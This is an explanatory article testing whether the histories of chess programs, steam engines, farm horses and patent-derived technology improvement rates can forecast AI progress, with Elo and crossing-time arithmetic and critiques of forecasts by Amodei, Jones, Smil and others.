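# Whether past progress in chess, engines and other technologies can forecast AI progress

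## What is compared when AI is likened to older technologies

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from an older technology with a long record, such as the steam engine, the chess program or the computer chip. They use its history to infer how fast, or in what way, AI systems will become more capable.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the history of chess to forecast AI progress in software. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, which cites Business Insider, he said that in software a person working with an AI system currently outperforms either one alone. The same was true in chess 15 to 20 years earlier, he said, when a person checking a program's moves could beat any unaided program or person. Chess programs have since overtaken such pairs, and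 Amodei expected the same in software, after a phase that might be "very brief".

Chess supports the order of events Amodei describes, but not the pace. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) recounts that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997. By Amodei's dates, a person and a program working together were still the strongest player at some point between 2006 and 2011, so that phase lasted at least nine years, counted from the match. He must therefore have based "very brief" on something other than chess.

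### Four inferences and their conditions

Rate transfer means inferring AI's speed of improvement from that of another technology. This works only if both technologies have a measure on which one step means a comparable amount of progress, and if whatever drives improvement (money, researchers, computing power) grows at a similar pace in both. If one technology improved by 10% a year while its developers' budgets grew by 5% a year, there is no reason to expect the same 10% from a technology whose developers' budgets double every year.

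A forecaster who doubts all that can still expect AI to improve steadily, or in jumps, because other technologies did. This is shape transfer, which does not predict how fast AI will improve. It requires the technologies to share a cause of the pattern, such as many teams making small improvements that add up to smooth progress. It also requires frequent measurements, because a record with one reading per decade looks smooth whatever happened between readings.

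Forecasts about human level involve a different quantity, the crossing time, which is how long a steadily improving machine takes to go from clearly worse than its rival to clearly better. Estimating it requires that the machine and the rival be measured on the same scale, that the forecaster define "clearly", and that the machine keep improving at the same pace through the whole range. When the crossing begins depends on how far below the rival the machine is today, so a forecaster could correctly predict a short crossing and still be wrong about its date by decades.

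The last inference uses a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened across a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. For AI the event of interest is usually a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study from AI Impacts, a research group that collects such histories, covers the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It reports no jump of more than ten years' progress, and one of four years' progress in 2008. But chess is only one case, and a base rate needs many technologies, chosen without regard to whether they jumped. It also needs a threshold fixed in advance, since the 2008 advance would count as a discontinuity with a threshold of four years but not ten. Finally, there must be a reason to put AI in the class, and forecasters disagree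 about which technologies belong there.

Trend extrapolation, continuing a measured series at its past rate, differs from all of these because it needs no second technology. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, continued the line and correctly predicted that a program would pass Kasparov in 1997. They were predicting chess ratings from earlier chess ratings, on a scale that already covered both the programs and Kasparov. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw no such metric in 2020 for general machine intelligence, the usual target of AI forecasts.

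### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in every period, and exponential when it multiplies by the same factor. A series that runs 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 over five years is exponential because it doubles each year. On an ordinary graph, where equal heights stand for equal differences, the line bends upward because the first step is 100 units tall and the last is 800. On a logarithmic graph, where equal heights stand for equal ratios, each doubling is equally tall, so the line is straight. The linear series 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 is straight on the ordinary graph and flattens on the logarithmic one.

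A yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, converts into a doubling time in years by

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

A quantity that grows 10% a year doubles in 7.3 years. At 41% a year it doubles in two years, and at 100% a year it doubles in one. Moore's law is commonly stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 18 months, which is equivalent to growth of 59% a year.

A percentage growth rate depends on which quantity the forecaster chose to measure, so forecasters can't freely apply a rate from one technology to another. If the mirrors of the largest telescopes grew in diameter by 10% a year, the light-gathering area of those same mirrors would grow by 21% a year, and the doubling time would fall from 7.3 years to 3.6 if the forecaster measured area instead of diameter.

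Anyone can turn a linear series into an exponential one by exponentiating the measure, and turn it back by taking logarithms, as the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. He proposed using the most natural measure for the task. For chess he chose the standard rating, because the chess world had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. A reader objected that games only put players in order of strength, so any number attached to strength is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition system gets wrong.

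The objection is serious for forecasts that apply an older technology's rate of progress to AI. It matters much less for forecasts of when AI will reach human level, because stretching the scale shifts the machine's and the human's scores together, so the date when the machine passes the human doesn't change.

Many technologies follow an S-curve: growth starts slowly, speeds up and flattens near a ceiling. Early on, such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. For example, three quantities could start at 1 and at first double every year, one without a ceiling, one with a ceiling of 10,000 and one with a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they would stand at 32, 31.9 and 31.0, differences smaller than ordinary measurement error. After ten years they would stand at 1,024, 929 and 506. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from an organisation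 that tests AI models, notes that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The Elo rating

Chess has a better scale than most technologies. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised and the international chess federation FIDE adopted in 1970, is a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts their expected score. With a win worth one point and a draw half a point, a player rated d points above an opponent has

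expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating gap | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 382 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, derives the Elo formula from odds. Dividing one player's odds of beating a typical opponent by another player's odds of doing so gives the first player's odds of beating the second. Taking logarithms turns that division into a subtraction, so only the difference between the two ratings matters, wherever they fall on the scale. The number 400 in the formula is partly a convention, because American chess already used classes 200 points wide and Elo chose his units so that a player rated one class above an opponent would score roughly 75%.

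Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each 100-point gain multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

An expected score differs from a probability of winning because a draw counts as half a win. A player who scores 64% may win 28% of the games, draw 72% and lose none. Draws are common at high levels. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg found that equally rated human players drew between 35% and 55% of their games, and equally rated engines (chess programs) between 46% and 84%. The formula is only approximate at large rating gaps. Weaker humans do somewhat better against strong opponents than it predicts, while Berg found that weaker engines do worse. FIDE's official conversion table (2023) matches the formula at gaps of 0, 100 and 200 points but gives 91% at 382 points, where the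 formula gives 90%.

The formula gives the time a machine takes to go from clearly worse than its rival to clearly better. If "clearly worse" means an expected score of 10% and "clearly better" means 90%, the machine must climb from 382 points below its rival to 382 above, a gain of 764 points. At 50 points a year, the historical pace for chess programs in Felten's post for Princeton CITP, that takes about 15 years. With thresholds of 24% and 76%, the machine needs to gain only 400 points, which takes eight years. Forecasters who call the change sudden or slow therefore need to state their thresholds as well as the pace.

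### Two measures for AI

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, which METR estimates for each task in a mostly software-based collection. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

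The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. The research group Epoch AI computes it using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Only comparisons between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning one model a score of 130 and another a score of 150.

The time horizon and the ECI both use mathematics similar to Elo's. As in the chess formula, a logistic (S-shaped) curve converts a gap into an expected result. For the time horizon, the gap is between the model's horizon and the length of the task, on a logarithmic scale. For Epoch AI's ECI, it is between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

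### Inputs, performance and effects

Even with good measures, a comparison can go wrong by matching different kinds of things, such as one technology's inputs with another's effects. Inputs are the resources developers use, such as spending, computing power and researchers' time. Performance is a result on some measure, such as an Elo rating or a time horizon. Effects are what happens in the world afterwards, such as which products people buy, which jobs change and how many horses a country keeps.

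Prost observes that the ratings of the best chess engines rose in an almost straight line from the mid-1960s to 2011, while computers improved exponentially. To explain this, he cites experiments in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that searching one ply deeper (one more move by one side) added about 200 rating points on average. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions the program has to examine, so computing power had to grow exponentially for ratings to rise steadily. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a similar relation for AI in February 2025, writing in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If he is right, forecasters who assume that AI capability grows as fast as AI spending will badly overestimate progress.

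In the same essay, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token (the unit of text that a model processes) between early 2023 and mid-2024, though his rule would produce only about a 32-fold drop over a year and a half. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted, Altman then compared this rate with Moore's law, which "changed the world" at a doubling every 18 months, and called the AI rate "unbelievably stronger". But the price of a fixed capability, the number of transistors on a chip and the amount of change in the world are separate quantities, so a faster fall in price does not establish that AI will change the world faster.

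Large gains in performance can also have little effect. Felten, answering a reader of his Princeton CITP post, noted that people could produce near-perfect chess players in practically unlimited numbers but do not bother, because it would change human life very little. Slashdot reports that Amodei, by contrast, moves from a result in chess to a forecast that entry-level office work will be disrupted within a few years, although the chess record contains no evidence about office work.

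### Four positions

Forecasters who accept all these distinctions still hold four main positions on the pace of AI. Some share the view in Andy Jones's essay "Horses" that a machine can improve steadily for a very long time and still overtake its rival within a few years. Others expect AI to improve as most technologies have, mostly by increments, with large jumps about as rare as they were elsewhere. A third group would extend AI's own measured trend and use other technologies only to estimate how far such extensions tend to miss. A fourth group disagrees with all three and thinks AI will depart from past patterns, because AI systems can take over the research that improves them, which no steam engine or chess program ever did.

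## The view that steady progress leads to sudden equivalence

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers Anthropic hired, gave *Horses* as a five-minute talk at a small workshop in the summer of 2025 and published the text that December. He argues that people who watch a machine improve steadily should still expect it to catch up with them suddenly.

He starts with steam engines, which appeared in 1700 and, by his account, got 20% better every decade for 200 years. For the first 120 of those years, horses were unaffected. But between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Computer chess followed the same pattern faster. Programs gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years from 1985. In 2000, a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer. Ten years later, the same grandmaster would lose 90% of them.

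For AI, Jones's measure of steady progress is spending on data centres. He estimates that the world spends the equivalent of 2% of US GDP on them each year, and he says the amount has been doubling steadily. His example of abrupt change comes from his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. That December Anthropic's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, colleagues were asking Jones 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of what he costs. Jones hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects much less.

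### How long a crossing lasts

Jones gives no formula, but his argument depends on one. Suppose a machine gains r points a year on some scale, and its rival sits at a fixed level on the same scale. The outcome is in doubt only while the machine is inside a band of width W around that level. Below the band the rival nearly always wins, and above it the machine does. The crossing time in years is therefore

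T = W / r.

The machine's starting point has no effect on T, the time it takes to cross the band. If the band is 500 points wide and a machine gains 50 points a year, it crosses in ten years, whether it started 1,000 points below the band and took 20 years to reach it or started 10,000 points below and took 200. The change can feel sudden even when progress is steady, as long as the band is narrow compared with the distance the machine has already covered.

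When a technology improves by a percentage, W becomes a ratio. Suppose an engine half as good as a horse replaces no horses, and one twice as good replaces them all. The engine has to improve fourfold between those points, and at 20% a decade that takes ln 4 / ln 1.2 = 7.6 decades, or 76 years. Jones says the horses disappeared in 20 years. At 20% a decade, an engine improves by only 44% in that time, enough to go from 17% worse than a horse to 20% better. A range that narrow is possible, because a farmer choosing between two ways of doing the same job may switch for a small saving. Otherwise, engines must have been improving much faster than 20% a decade when the horses disappeared.

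Rivals also differ in strength. If the weakest and the strongest are S points apart, the machine needs (W + S) / r years to go from first challenging the weakest to decisively beating the strongest. It can therefore pass each rival quickly but still take a long time to pass them all.

### Testing the chess claim

Jones's rate is about right. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses as its baseline, starts in 1984 with a program rated at 1,631 points. By July 2020 the leading program was rated at 3,558, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That is an average gain of 54 points a year.

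At 50 points a year, the 764-point swing that takes the human's expected score from 90% to 10% would need 15 years, not the ten Jones gives. A program gains only 500 points in ten years. If it goes from 250 points behind the human to 250 ahead, the human's expected score falls from 81% to 19%. If the human starts at 90%, as Jones has it, the program finishes only 118 points ahead and the human still scores 34%. Jones's figures would require a gain of 76 points a year. He also refers to games won and lost, which is a stricter standard than expected score because grandmasters often draw.

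The swing from 81% to 19% happens to fit Garry Kasparov quite well. AI Impacts gives the program Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2,902 in 2006 and Kasparov 2,851, so at 50 points a year the two were level in about 2005. Engines would have caught up with a weaker grandmaster earlier, and that player would have scored further below 90% against them in 2000 than Kasparov.

The error barely affects the argument, since 15 years is still short compared with the history of computer chess. Using a single grandmaster as the rival is a bigger problem. AI Impacts puts the human range at 800 points for a beginner to 2,882 for the highest rating any person has held. At 50 points a year, a program needs about 57 years to go from scoring 10% against the beginner to scoring 90% against the record holder. AI Impacts counts about 49 years from beginner level in 1957 to superhuman level in 2006, though it could not trace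 the source of the 1957 rating.

Other tasks have taken very different lengths of time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. For classifying ImageNet photographs, AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. In chess, the change was fairly quick for individual players but slow for players as a group, so a forecaster who uses chess to predict "sudden" change has to specify whether it would be sudden for individuals or for the group.

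### Two centuries of steam

An improvement of 20% a decade is 1.8% a year. At that rate an engine gets twice as good every 38 years and about 38 times as good in two centuries. Jones doesn't say what "better" means, but thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that an engine turns into useful work, fits his figure closely.

The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, puts the efficiency of steam engines at 0.5% in about 1750 (Thomas Newcomen's), 2% in 1800 (James Watt's), 10% by 1850 (George Corliss's) and 20% by 1900. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*, from a university research group, also gives 0.5% for Newcomen's engine of 1712, with 2 to 3% for Watt's and 25% for steam by the early twentieth century. The rates below are based on DeLong's figures and the 1712 figure.

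| Period | Efficiency | Improvement | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1712–1750 | 0.5% to 0.5% | none | 0% |
| 1750–1800 | 0.5% to 2% | 4-fold | 32% |
| 1800–1850 | 2% to 10% | 5-fold | 38% |
| 1850–1900 | 10% to 20% | 2-fold | 15% |
| Whole period | 0.5% to 20% | 40-fold | 22% |

Jones's average is very good, but progress does not seem to have been steady, even allowing for how rough these numbers are. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes a massive leap from Newcomen to Watt and less dramatic gains afterwards. Measured in ratios, however, DeLong's figures show that the fastest half-century of improvement came after Watt, when engineers moved to hotter steam at higher pressure. Leipzig University attributes the 3% efficiency of Watt's engine partly to its low pressure, about 0.3 bar above atmospheric pressure, and partly to friction. How quickly a machine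 crosses the band depends on its rate of improvement while inside it, and for steam that rate could have been anything from zero to 38% a decade.

The comparison also depends on whether horses and engines competed on efficiency. Even the early engines were more powerful than a horse. DeLong recounts that Watt set the value of one horsepower by watching a horse turn a mill wheel, so that he could tell buyers how many horses an engine would replace. His first engines delivered about six horsepower, according to the University of Houston, and Newcomen's had delivered nearly as much. But a Newcomen engine was a two-storey structure, so farmers could not take it into a field.

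Efficiency doesn't explain when engines replaced horses either. Steam engines had improved about 40-fold by 1900, and the number of horses on American farms was still rising. The petrol engine, which did displace horses, was at first less efficient than the steam engines it competed with, so an observer ranking engines by efficiency in 1886 would have picked steam. Visualizing Energy puts the efficiency of Karl Benz's 1886 engine at under 5%, half of what Corliss's steam engine had reached a generation earlier, and that of petrol engines in the 1950s at about 30%. That is a gain of at least 30% a decade, considerably faster than the long-run average for steam.

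### When the horses went

The US Census Bureau published counts of farm horses and mules going back to 1840 in *Livestock and Livestock Products*, part of its 1959 Census of Agriculture. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimated tractors' share of the pulling power on American farms.

| Year | Farm horses and mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 million | no estimate |
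| 1910 | 24.1 million | no estimate |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959 (horsepower: 1960) | 3.0 million | 97% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of animals fell by 60%, well short of Jones's 90%. Later in the talk, he says that 93% of the 25 million horses of 1920 were gone "not very long after". By 1959, almost four decades later, the number on farms had fallen by 88%.

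Jones's figure of 120 years in which engines improved without affecting horses is too low. Counted from 1700, that period ends in 1820, but the number of horses and mules on American farms rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920. Olmstead and Rhode date the peak to 1918, at 26.7 million. Engines had been improving for more than two centuries before the number of horses began to fall. The figure of 120 years would be about right if Jones had counted from about 1800, when Watt's engines were already in use. He also dates the start of the collapse too late, since farms had already lost 6.3 million animals by 1930, and the Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* included a study of the causes.

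The number of horses and mules on farms didn't fall especially suddenly either. Farms lost 6.3 million in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the next nine years, which is close to a straight line. The percentage decline, however, accelerated. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives falls of 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950 and 57% from 1950 to 1958, or about 3%, 6% and 10% a year. Much of this acceleration comes from dividing similar losses by a shrinking herd.

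Tractors' share of horsepower rose from 11% to 88% in 30 years. That is about twice as long as a chess program takes to go from an expected score of 10% to 90%, though the comparison is rough.

Jones's story fits much better away from farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89% in 15 years, most of it in the last five.

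### What the tractor had to learn to do

Farms took longer because a farm horse did many different jobs and the first tractors did only a few of them. Olmstead and Rhode describe the petrol tractors of the 1900s as behemoths, modelled on giant steam ploughs. A farmer could use one to plough, harrow or run stationary machinery by a belt, but not to cultivate between rows of growing crops. Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. The Bull of 1913 was small and agile, and Henry Ford began mass-producing the Fordson in 1917. McCormick-Deering's Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor able to work among row crops, and it could also drive the implements it towed.

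More modest changes also mattered. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced in 1932, made tractors last longer and let farmers use them for hauling and on scattered fields. They raised pulling efficiency by as much as 50% in some applications. An agricultural engineer told Olmstead and Rhode that his tractors lost power and needed valve work within a year before better air filters became available.

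A graph of engine efficiency would show none of this. Gross, an economist who studied the spread of the tractor, concludes that explaining how a technology spreads means explaining its number of uses as well as its number of users. In the crossing formula, the farm horse counts as many rivals at different levels, and S was large. The tractor overtook the horse at ploughing years before it did at cultivating corn.

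Price mattered too. Csorba cites a study of southern farms in 1943 in which tractors cut the operating cost per acre on some operations by up to half compared with mules. Tractors were also faster. But farmers with small acreages of cotton or tobacco often could not afford a tractor and its implements, and in 1958 the south-eastern states still had more than 38% of the country's horses and mules.

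### Why horses prospered first

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what the horse's decline implies for human work, points out that better technology increased the demand for horses for most of the steam age, which Jones leaves out. A horse towing a barge could move 50 times as much weight as a horse with a cart, but canals did not reduce the number of horses in England, because cheaper transport led people to move more goods. Railways ended some horse work almost at once. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

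The historian Matthew Lowenstein gives the same account in an interview for the Hoover Institution. He places the turning point no later than about 1920, when machines could do almost anything a horse could, and do it better. Even then, farmers needed trucks, combine harvesters and roads to market before they could give up their animals.

This history partly supports Jones. Nearly all the coaches disappeared within three years, far faster than the two decades he gives for horses as a whole. But the coaches did one kind of work on one route, and answering new hires' questions was also one kind of work, which Jones calls only part of his job. His figures also suggest that demand grew. Claude's 30,000 questions a month are more than seven times the 4,000 that people had been answering, so people cannot have been going to answer most of them. Conffab's *Horses* (2025), which reproduces the opening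 of the talk, describes his chart as showing that Claude's answers rose steeply from October 2024 and passed the human ones by early 2025, while the human ones declined gradually from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

How abruptly a technology replaces people or animals across many tasks depends on how close together in time it surpasses them at each task. Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, better by a similar factor at everything horses did, whereas AI's advantage over people varies enormously between tasks. His subject is wages, but if he is right, AI will surpass people at different tasks at different times, and so overtake them more gradually than engines overtook horses. However, his description of engines fits the tractors of 1950 much better than those of 1915, which were excellent at some farm jobs and useless at others.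 That unevenness delayed the replacement of horses by a few decades but did not prevent it.

DeLong distinguishes between horses and coal. Steam engines replaced horses at some work, but they made coal more valuable, because each ton did more work and people found many more uses for it. He expects occupations that can use AI as a complement to resemble coal at first, but thinks any given set of tasks may later become like horses. Demand for human workers is therefore a poor measure of AI progress, since it can keep rising until AI starts to replace them.

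### Capability, price and adoption

A machine can also be better for years before most people use it. Watt's engines burned far less coal than Newcomen's, but the University of Houston reports that fewer than 500 of the more than 2,000 steam engines built in England by 1800 were his. Olmstead and Rhode found that in 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19% had both, and under 5% had a tractor and no animals. The Great Depression had slowed tractor purchases everywhere.

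Horses also became cheaper to keep as tractors spread. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so every team a farmer gave up left more feed for the rest. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. The simple formula assumes that the rival does not improve. If it improves at a rate h, the crossing takes W / (r − h) years. Cheaper hay raised h.

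Counting animals, however, makes the change look slower than it was, because farmers had good reason to keep a healthy team until it wore out. Olmstead and Rhode, who analyse the shift to tractors as one long-lived asset replacing another, conclude that it was far faster than historians had generally thought. New purchases show this best. General-purpose tractors went from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940, and within six years of the introduction of rubber tyres, 95% of new tractors had them. Many of the remaining horses also did little work. Csorba reports that in 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days in the year.

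The comparison supports Jones here. A new hire at Anthropic could ask Claude instead of a colleague without having to buy a machine or give up a team of horses, as farmers did. If Claude really costs a thousandth of what Jones does, employers have little reason to wait for a lower price, and they could adopt AI much sooner after it becomes capable than farmers adopted engines.

### How much carries over to AI

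To estimate when AI will overtake people, a forecaster needs its rate of improvement and the width of the range in which AI and people are closely matched. Jones gives neither. His AI trend tracks spending on data centres, which is an input, and spending can double every year while capability rises only by equal steps, as in chess. Human ability also can't be placed on a scale of data-centre spending, so no level of spending marks the point at which AI equals people.

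The count of questions is closer to what he needs, because his colleagues and Claude were doing the same task. But it records whom people asked, which can change when a company makes a model easier to reach or when the model improves. It also covers only one task at one company.

His argument still holds if a machine improves steadily on a scale that also measures its rivals, and if the rivals and their tasks are close together on that scale. The period in which the machine overtakes them will then be short compared with the history before it. City horses met those conditions fairly well, as does any single chess player. Farm horses and the whole population of chess players did not, and machines overtook them over a period of decades.

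Forecasting the date of the crossing is a separate problem. If engines improve by 20% a decade, a forecaster who misjudges by a factor of two how good an engine must be to replace a horse will get the date wrong by 38 years, even if they get the length of the crossing right. Counting horses would not have helped, since American farms had more of them in 1910 than at any earlier census, and the number peaked eight years later.

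## The view that AI should be expected to improve like most technologies

The steam engines Jones describes improved by about 1.8% a year. He sees that as slow progress before a sudden change, but other forecasters see it as the normal rate at which technologies improve. They think someone who knows only that AI is a technology should start from the rates at which other technologies improved, and should want strong evidence before predicting much faster improvement.

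### Microchips as the exception

In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil argues that Moore's law has misled people about how fast technology improves, so they expect electric cars, cancer treatments and the replacement of fossil fuels to progress as quickly as microchips. Smil calculated long-run rates of improvement for technologies that supply food, energy, materials and transport, and found that most gains fall between 1.5% and 3% a year.

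| Measure | Period | Change per year | Years to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | +1.5% | 47 |
| US corn yield | since 1950 | +2% | 35 |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | +2.5% | 28 |
| Indoor lighting, light per watt | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 27 |
| Outdoor lighting, light per watt | 1881–2014 | +3.1% | 23 |
| Energy needed per ton of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 |

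The gap widens quickly as these rates compound. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the number of components on a chip by about 100, while a turbogenerator improving at 1.5% a year becomes 16% more efficient. Even from the steam turbogenerators of 1900 to the combined gas and steam plants of 2000, efficiency rose only 1.8% a year, the same as Jones's figure for early steam engines.

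Smil picked his examples to make a point, so they can't supply a base rate. Most of them are also efficiencies, which physics limits. A power plant that already turns 40% of its heat into electricity can never become more than 2.5 times as efficient. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task an AI system can complete.

Smil's argument also allows for AI to be an exception. He accepts that better chips brought rapid progress to products that depend on them, such as computers and digital cameras. AI systems also run on chips, so there is more reason to expect rapid progress in AI than in corn or steel.

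### Predicting the rates of 1,757 technologies

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate improvement rates for nearly every technology. They sorted US patents into 1,757 domains, each a set of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific knowledge. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, these domains cover 97% of the US patent system. Earlier research had measured improvement rates for only 30 technologies, which accounted for less than 15% of the patents, so the team had to predict the rest.

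The researchers predicted improvement rates from patent citations. Patents cite earlier patents, and the citations form a network in which some inventions are more central than others. For the 30 technologies with measured rates, the researchers worked out how the rate of improvement was related to the centrality of the patents. They then calculated centrality for every domain and used it to predict the domain's rate. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) reports that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. That is a strong relationship, but the prediction for any single technology could still be far off.

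The average predicted improvement rate was 19.19% a year, and 82.7% of domains were predicted to improve by less than 25% a year. A forecaster who knew only that AI was one of these domains would give it about a one-in-six chance of improving faster than that. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor of its improvement rate, so a surge of inventive activity in AI is not enough reason to expect it to be one of the fast-improving domains.

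Singh and colleagues agree with Smil that very fast improvement is rare, but they disagree about what rate is normal. A technology that improves by 3% a year, the top of Smil's usual range, takes 23 years to double in performance, compared with about four years at 19.19%. In the team's 2021 version of the survey, even the slowest domain, mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, improves by 2% a year, faster than Smil's turbogenerators. It seems more likely that Smil and the survey use different kinds of measure than that almost every technology improves faster than power plants.

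Corn is a useful check on the patent method because its yield is easy to measure. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) found that yields rose by 1.2% to 2.4% a year, in line with Smil's 2%. Earlier patent models predicted 1.5% from patents filed before 2008. But patenting practices for corn changed in 2008, and predictions that included later patents no longer matched the measured growth in yields. A predicted rate can therefore change because companies file patents differently, even if the technology improves at the same speed. The survey of all domains used patents up to 2015.

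The method's predictions are weakest for software, the kind of technology most relevant to AI. In the 2020 version, the fastest domain was a kind of software, with a predicted improvement rate of 228.8% a year. In the 2021 version, the fastest was a different domain, at 216%. MIT News reports that most domains improving faster than microchips are software and algorithms, but it also quotes Singh as saying that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured the performance of software over long periods. None of the 28 measured technologies that Barry and colleagues list is a kind of software, and the fastest of them, sending information by optical fibre and similar means, improved by 65.1% a year. Predictions above 200% are therefore far outside the range of measured cases that could be used to test the method.

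The size of these high rates is also ambiguous. Singh and colleagues define the rate as k in the formula

performance after t years = starting performance × e^(kt),

but report it as a percentage per year. For slow technologies the two are almost the same, since a k of 0.14 means growth of 15% a year. For the fastest domain they are very different. If 228.8% is ordinary annual growth, performance multiplies by 3.3 each year. If it is k, performance multiplies by 9.9. Smil's figure for chips has the same problem: he equates a doubling every 18 months with 46% a year, which is the value of k, while ordinary annual growth would be 59%.

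### Which rate is "the rate of engines"?

A forecaster looking for the rate at which engines improve can find several answers.

| Technology | Source | Rate per year | Years to double | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam turbogenerators, efficiency | Smil | 1.5% | 47 | measured |
| New US cars, fuel economy | Smil | 2.5% | 28 | measured |
| Combustion engines | Barry and colleagues | 5.7% | 12 | measured |
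| Combustion engines | Singh and colleagues | 14.0% | 5 | predicted from patents |

Prediction error explains part of the spread. The predicted rate for combustion engines is about 2.5 times the measured one, even though they were among the technologies with measured rates.

The 5.7% is still more than twice Smil's rate for the fuel economy of cars, mostly because of the choice of measure. Magee began by deciding which measures best represented productivity in each field, such as a product's price or the speed of manufacturing it, according to MIT News. Engineers can make an engine lighter, cheaper or more powerful without getting much more work from each litre of fuel. Fuel economy also depends on the rest of the car, so a heavier body can cancel out the gains from a better engine.

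A machine that improves by 1.5% a year becomes 35% better in 20 years, while one that improves by 14% a year becomes about 14 times as good. Either figure could be called "the rate of engines", so anyone who applies such a rate to AI has to specify the engine, the measure, and whether the rate was measured or predicted. Even then, AI measures such as time horizons and ECI scores don't resemble fuel economy.

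### AI as normal technology

The best-known modern statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds.

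Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Individuals learn to use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Then organisations, laws and habits adapt. Progress at one stage doesn't remove the obstacles at the next. A better model may write code faster, but it can't make a hospital change its procedures or a legislature change the law.

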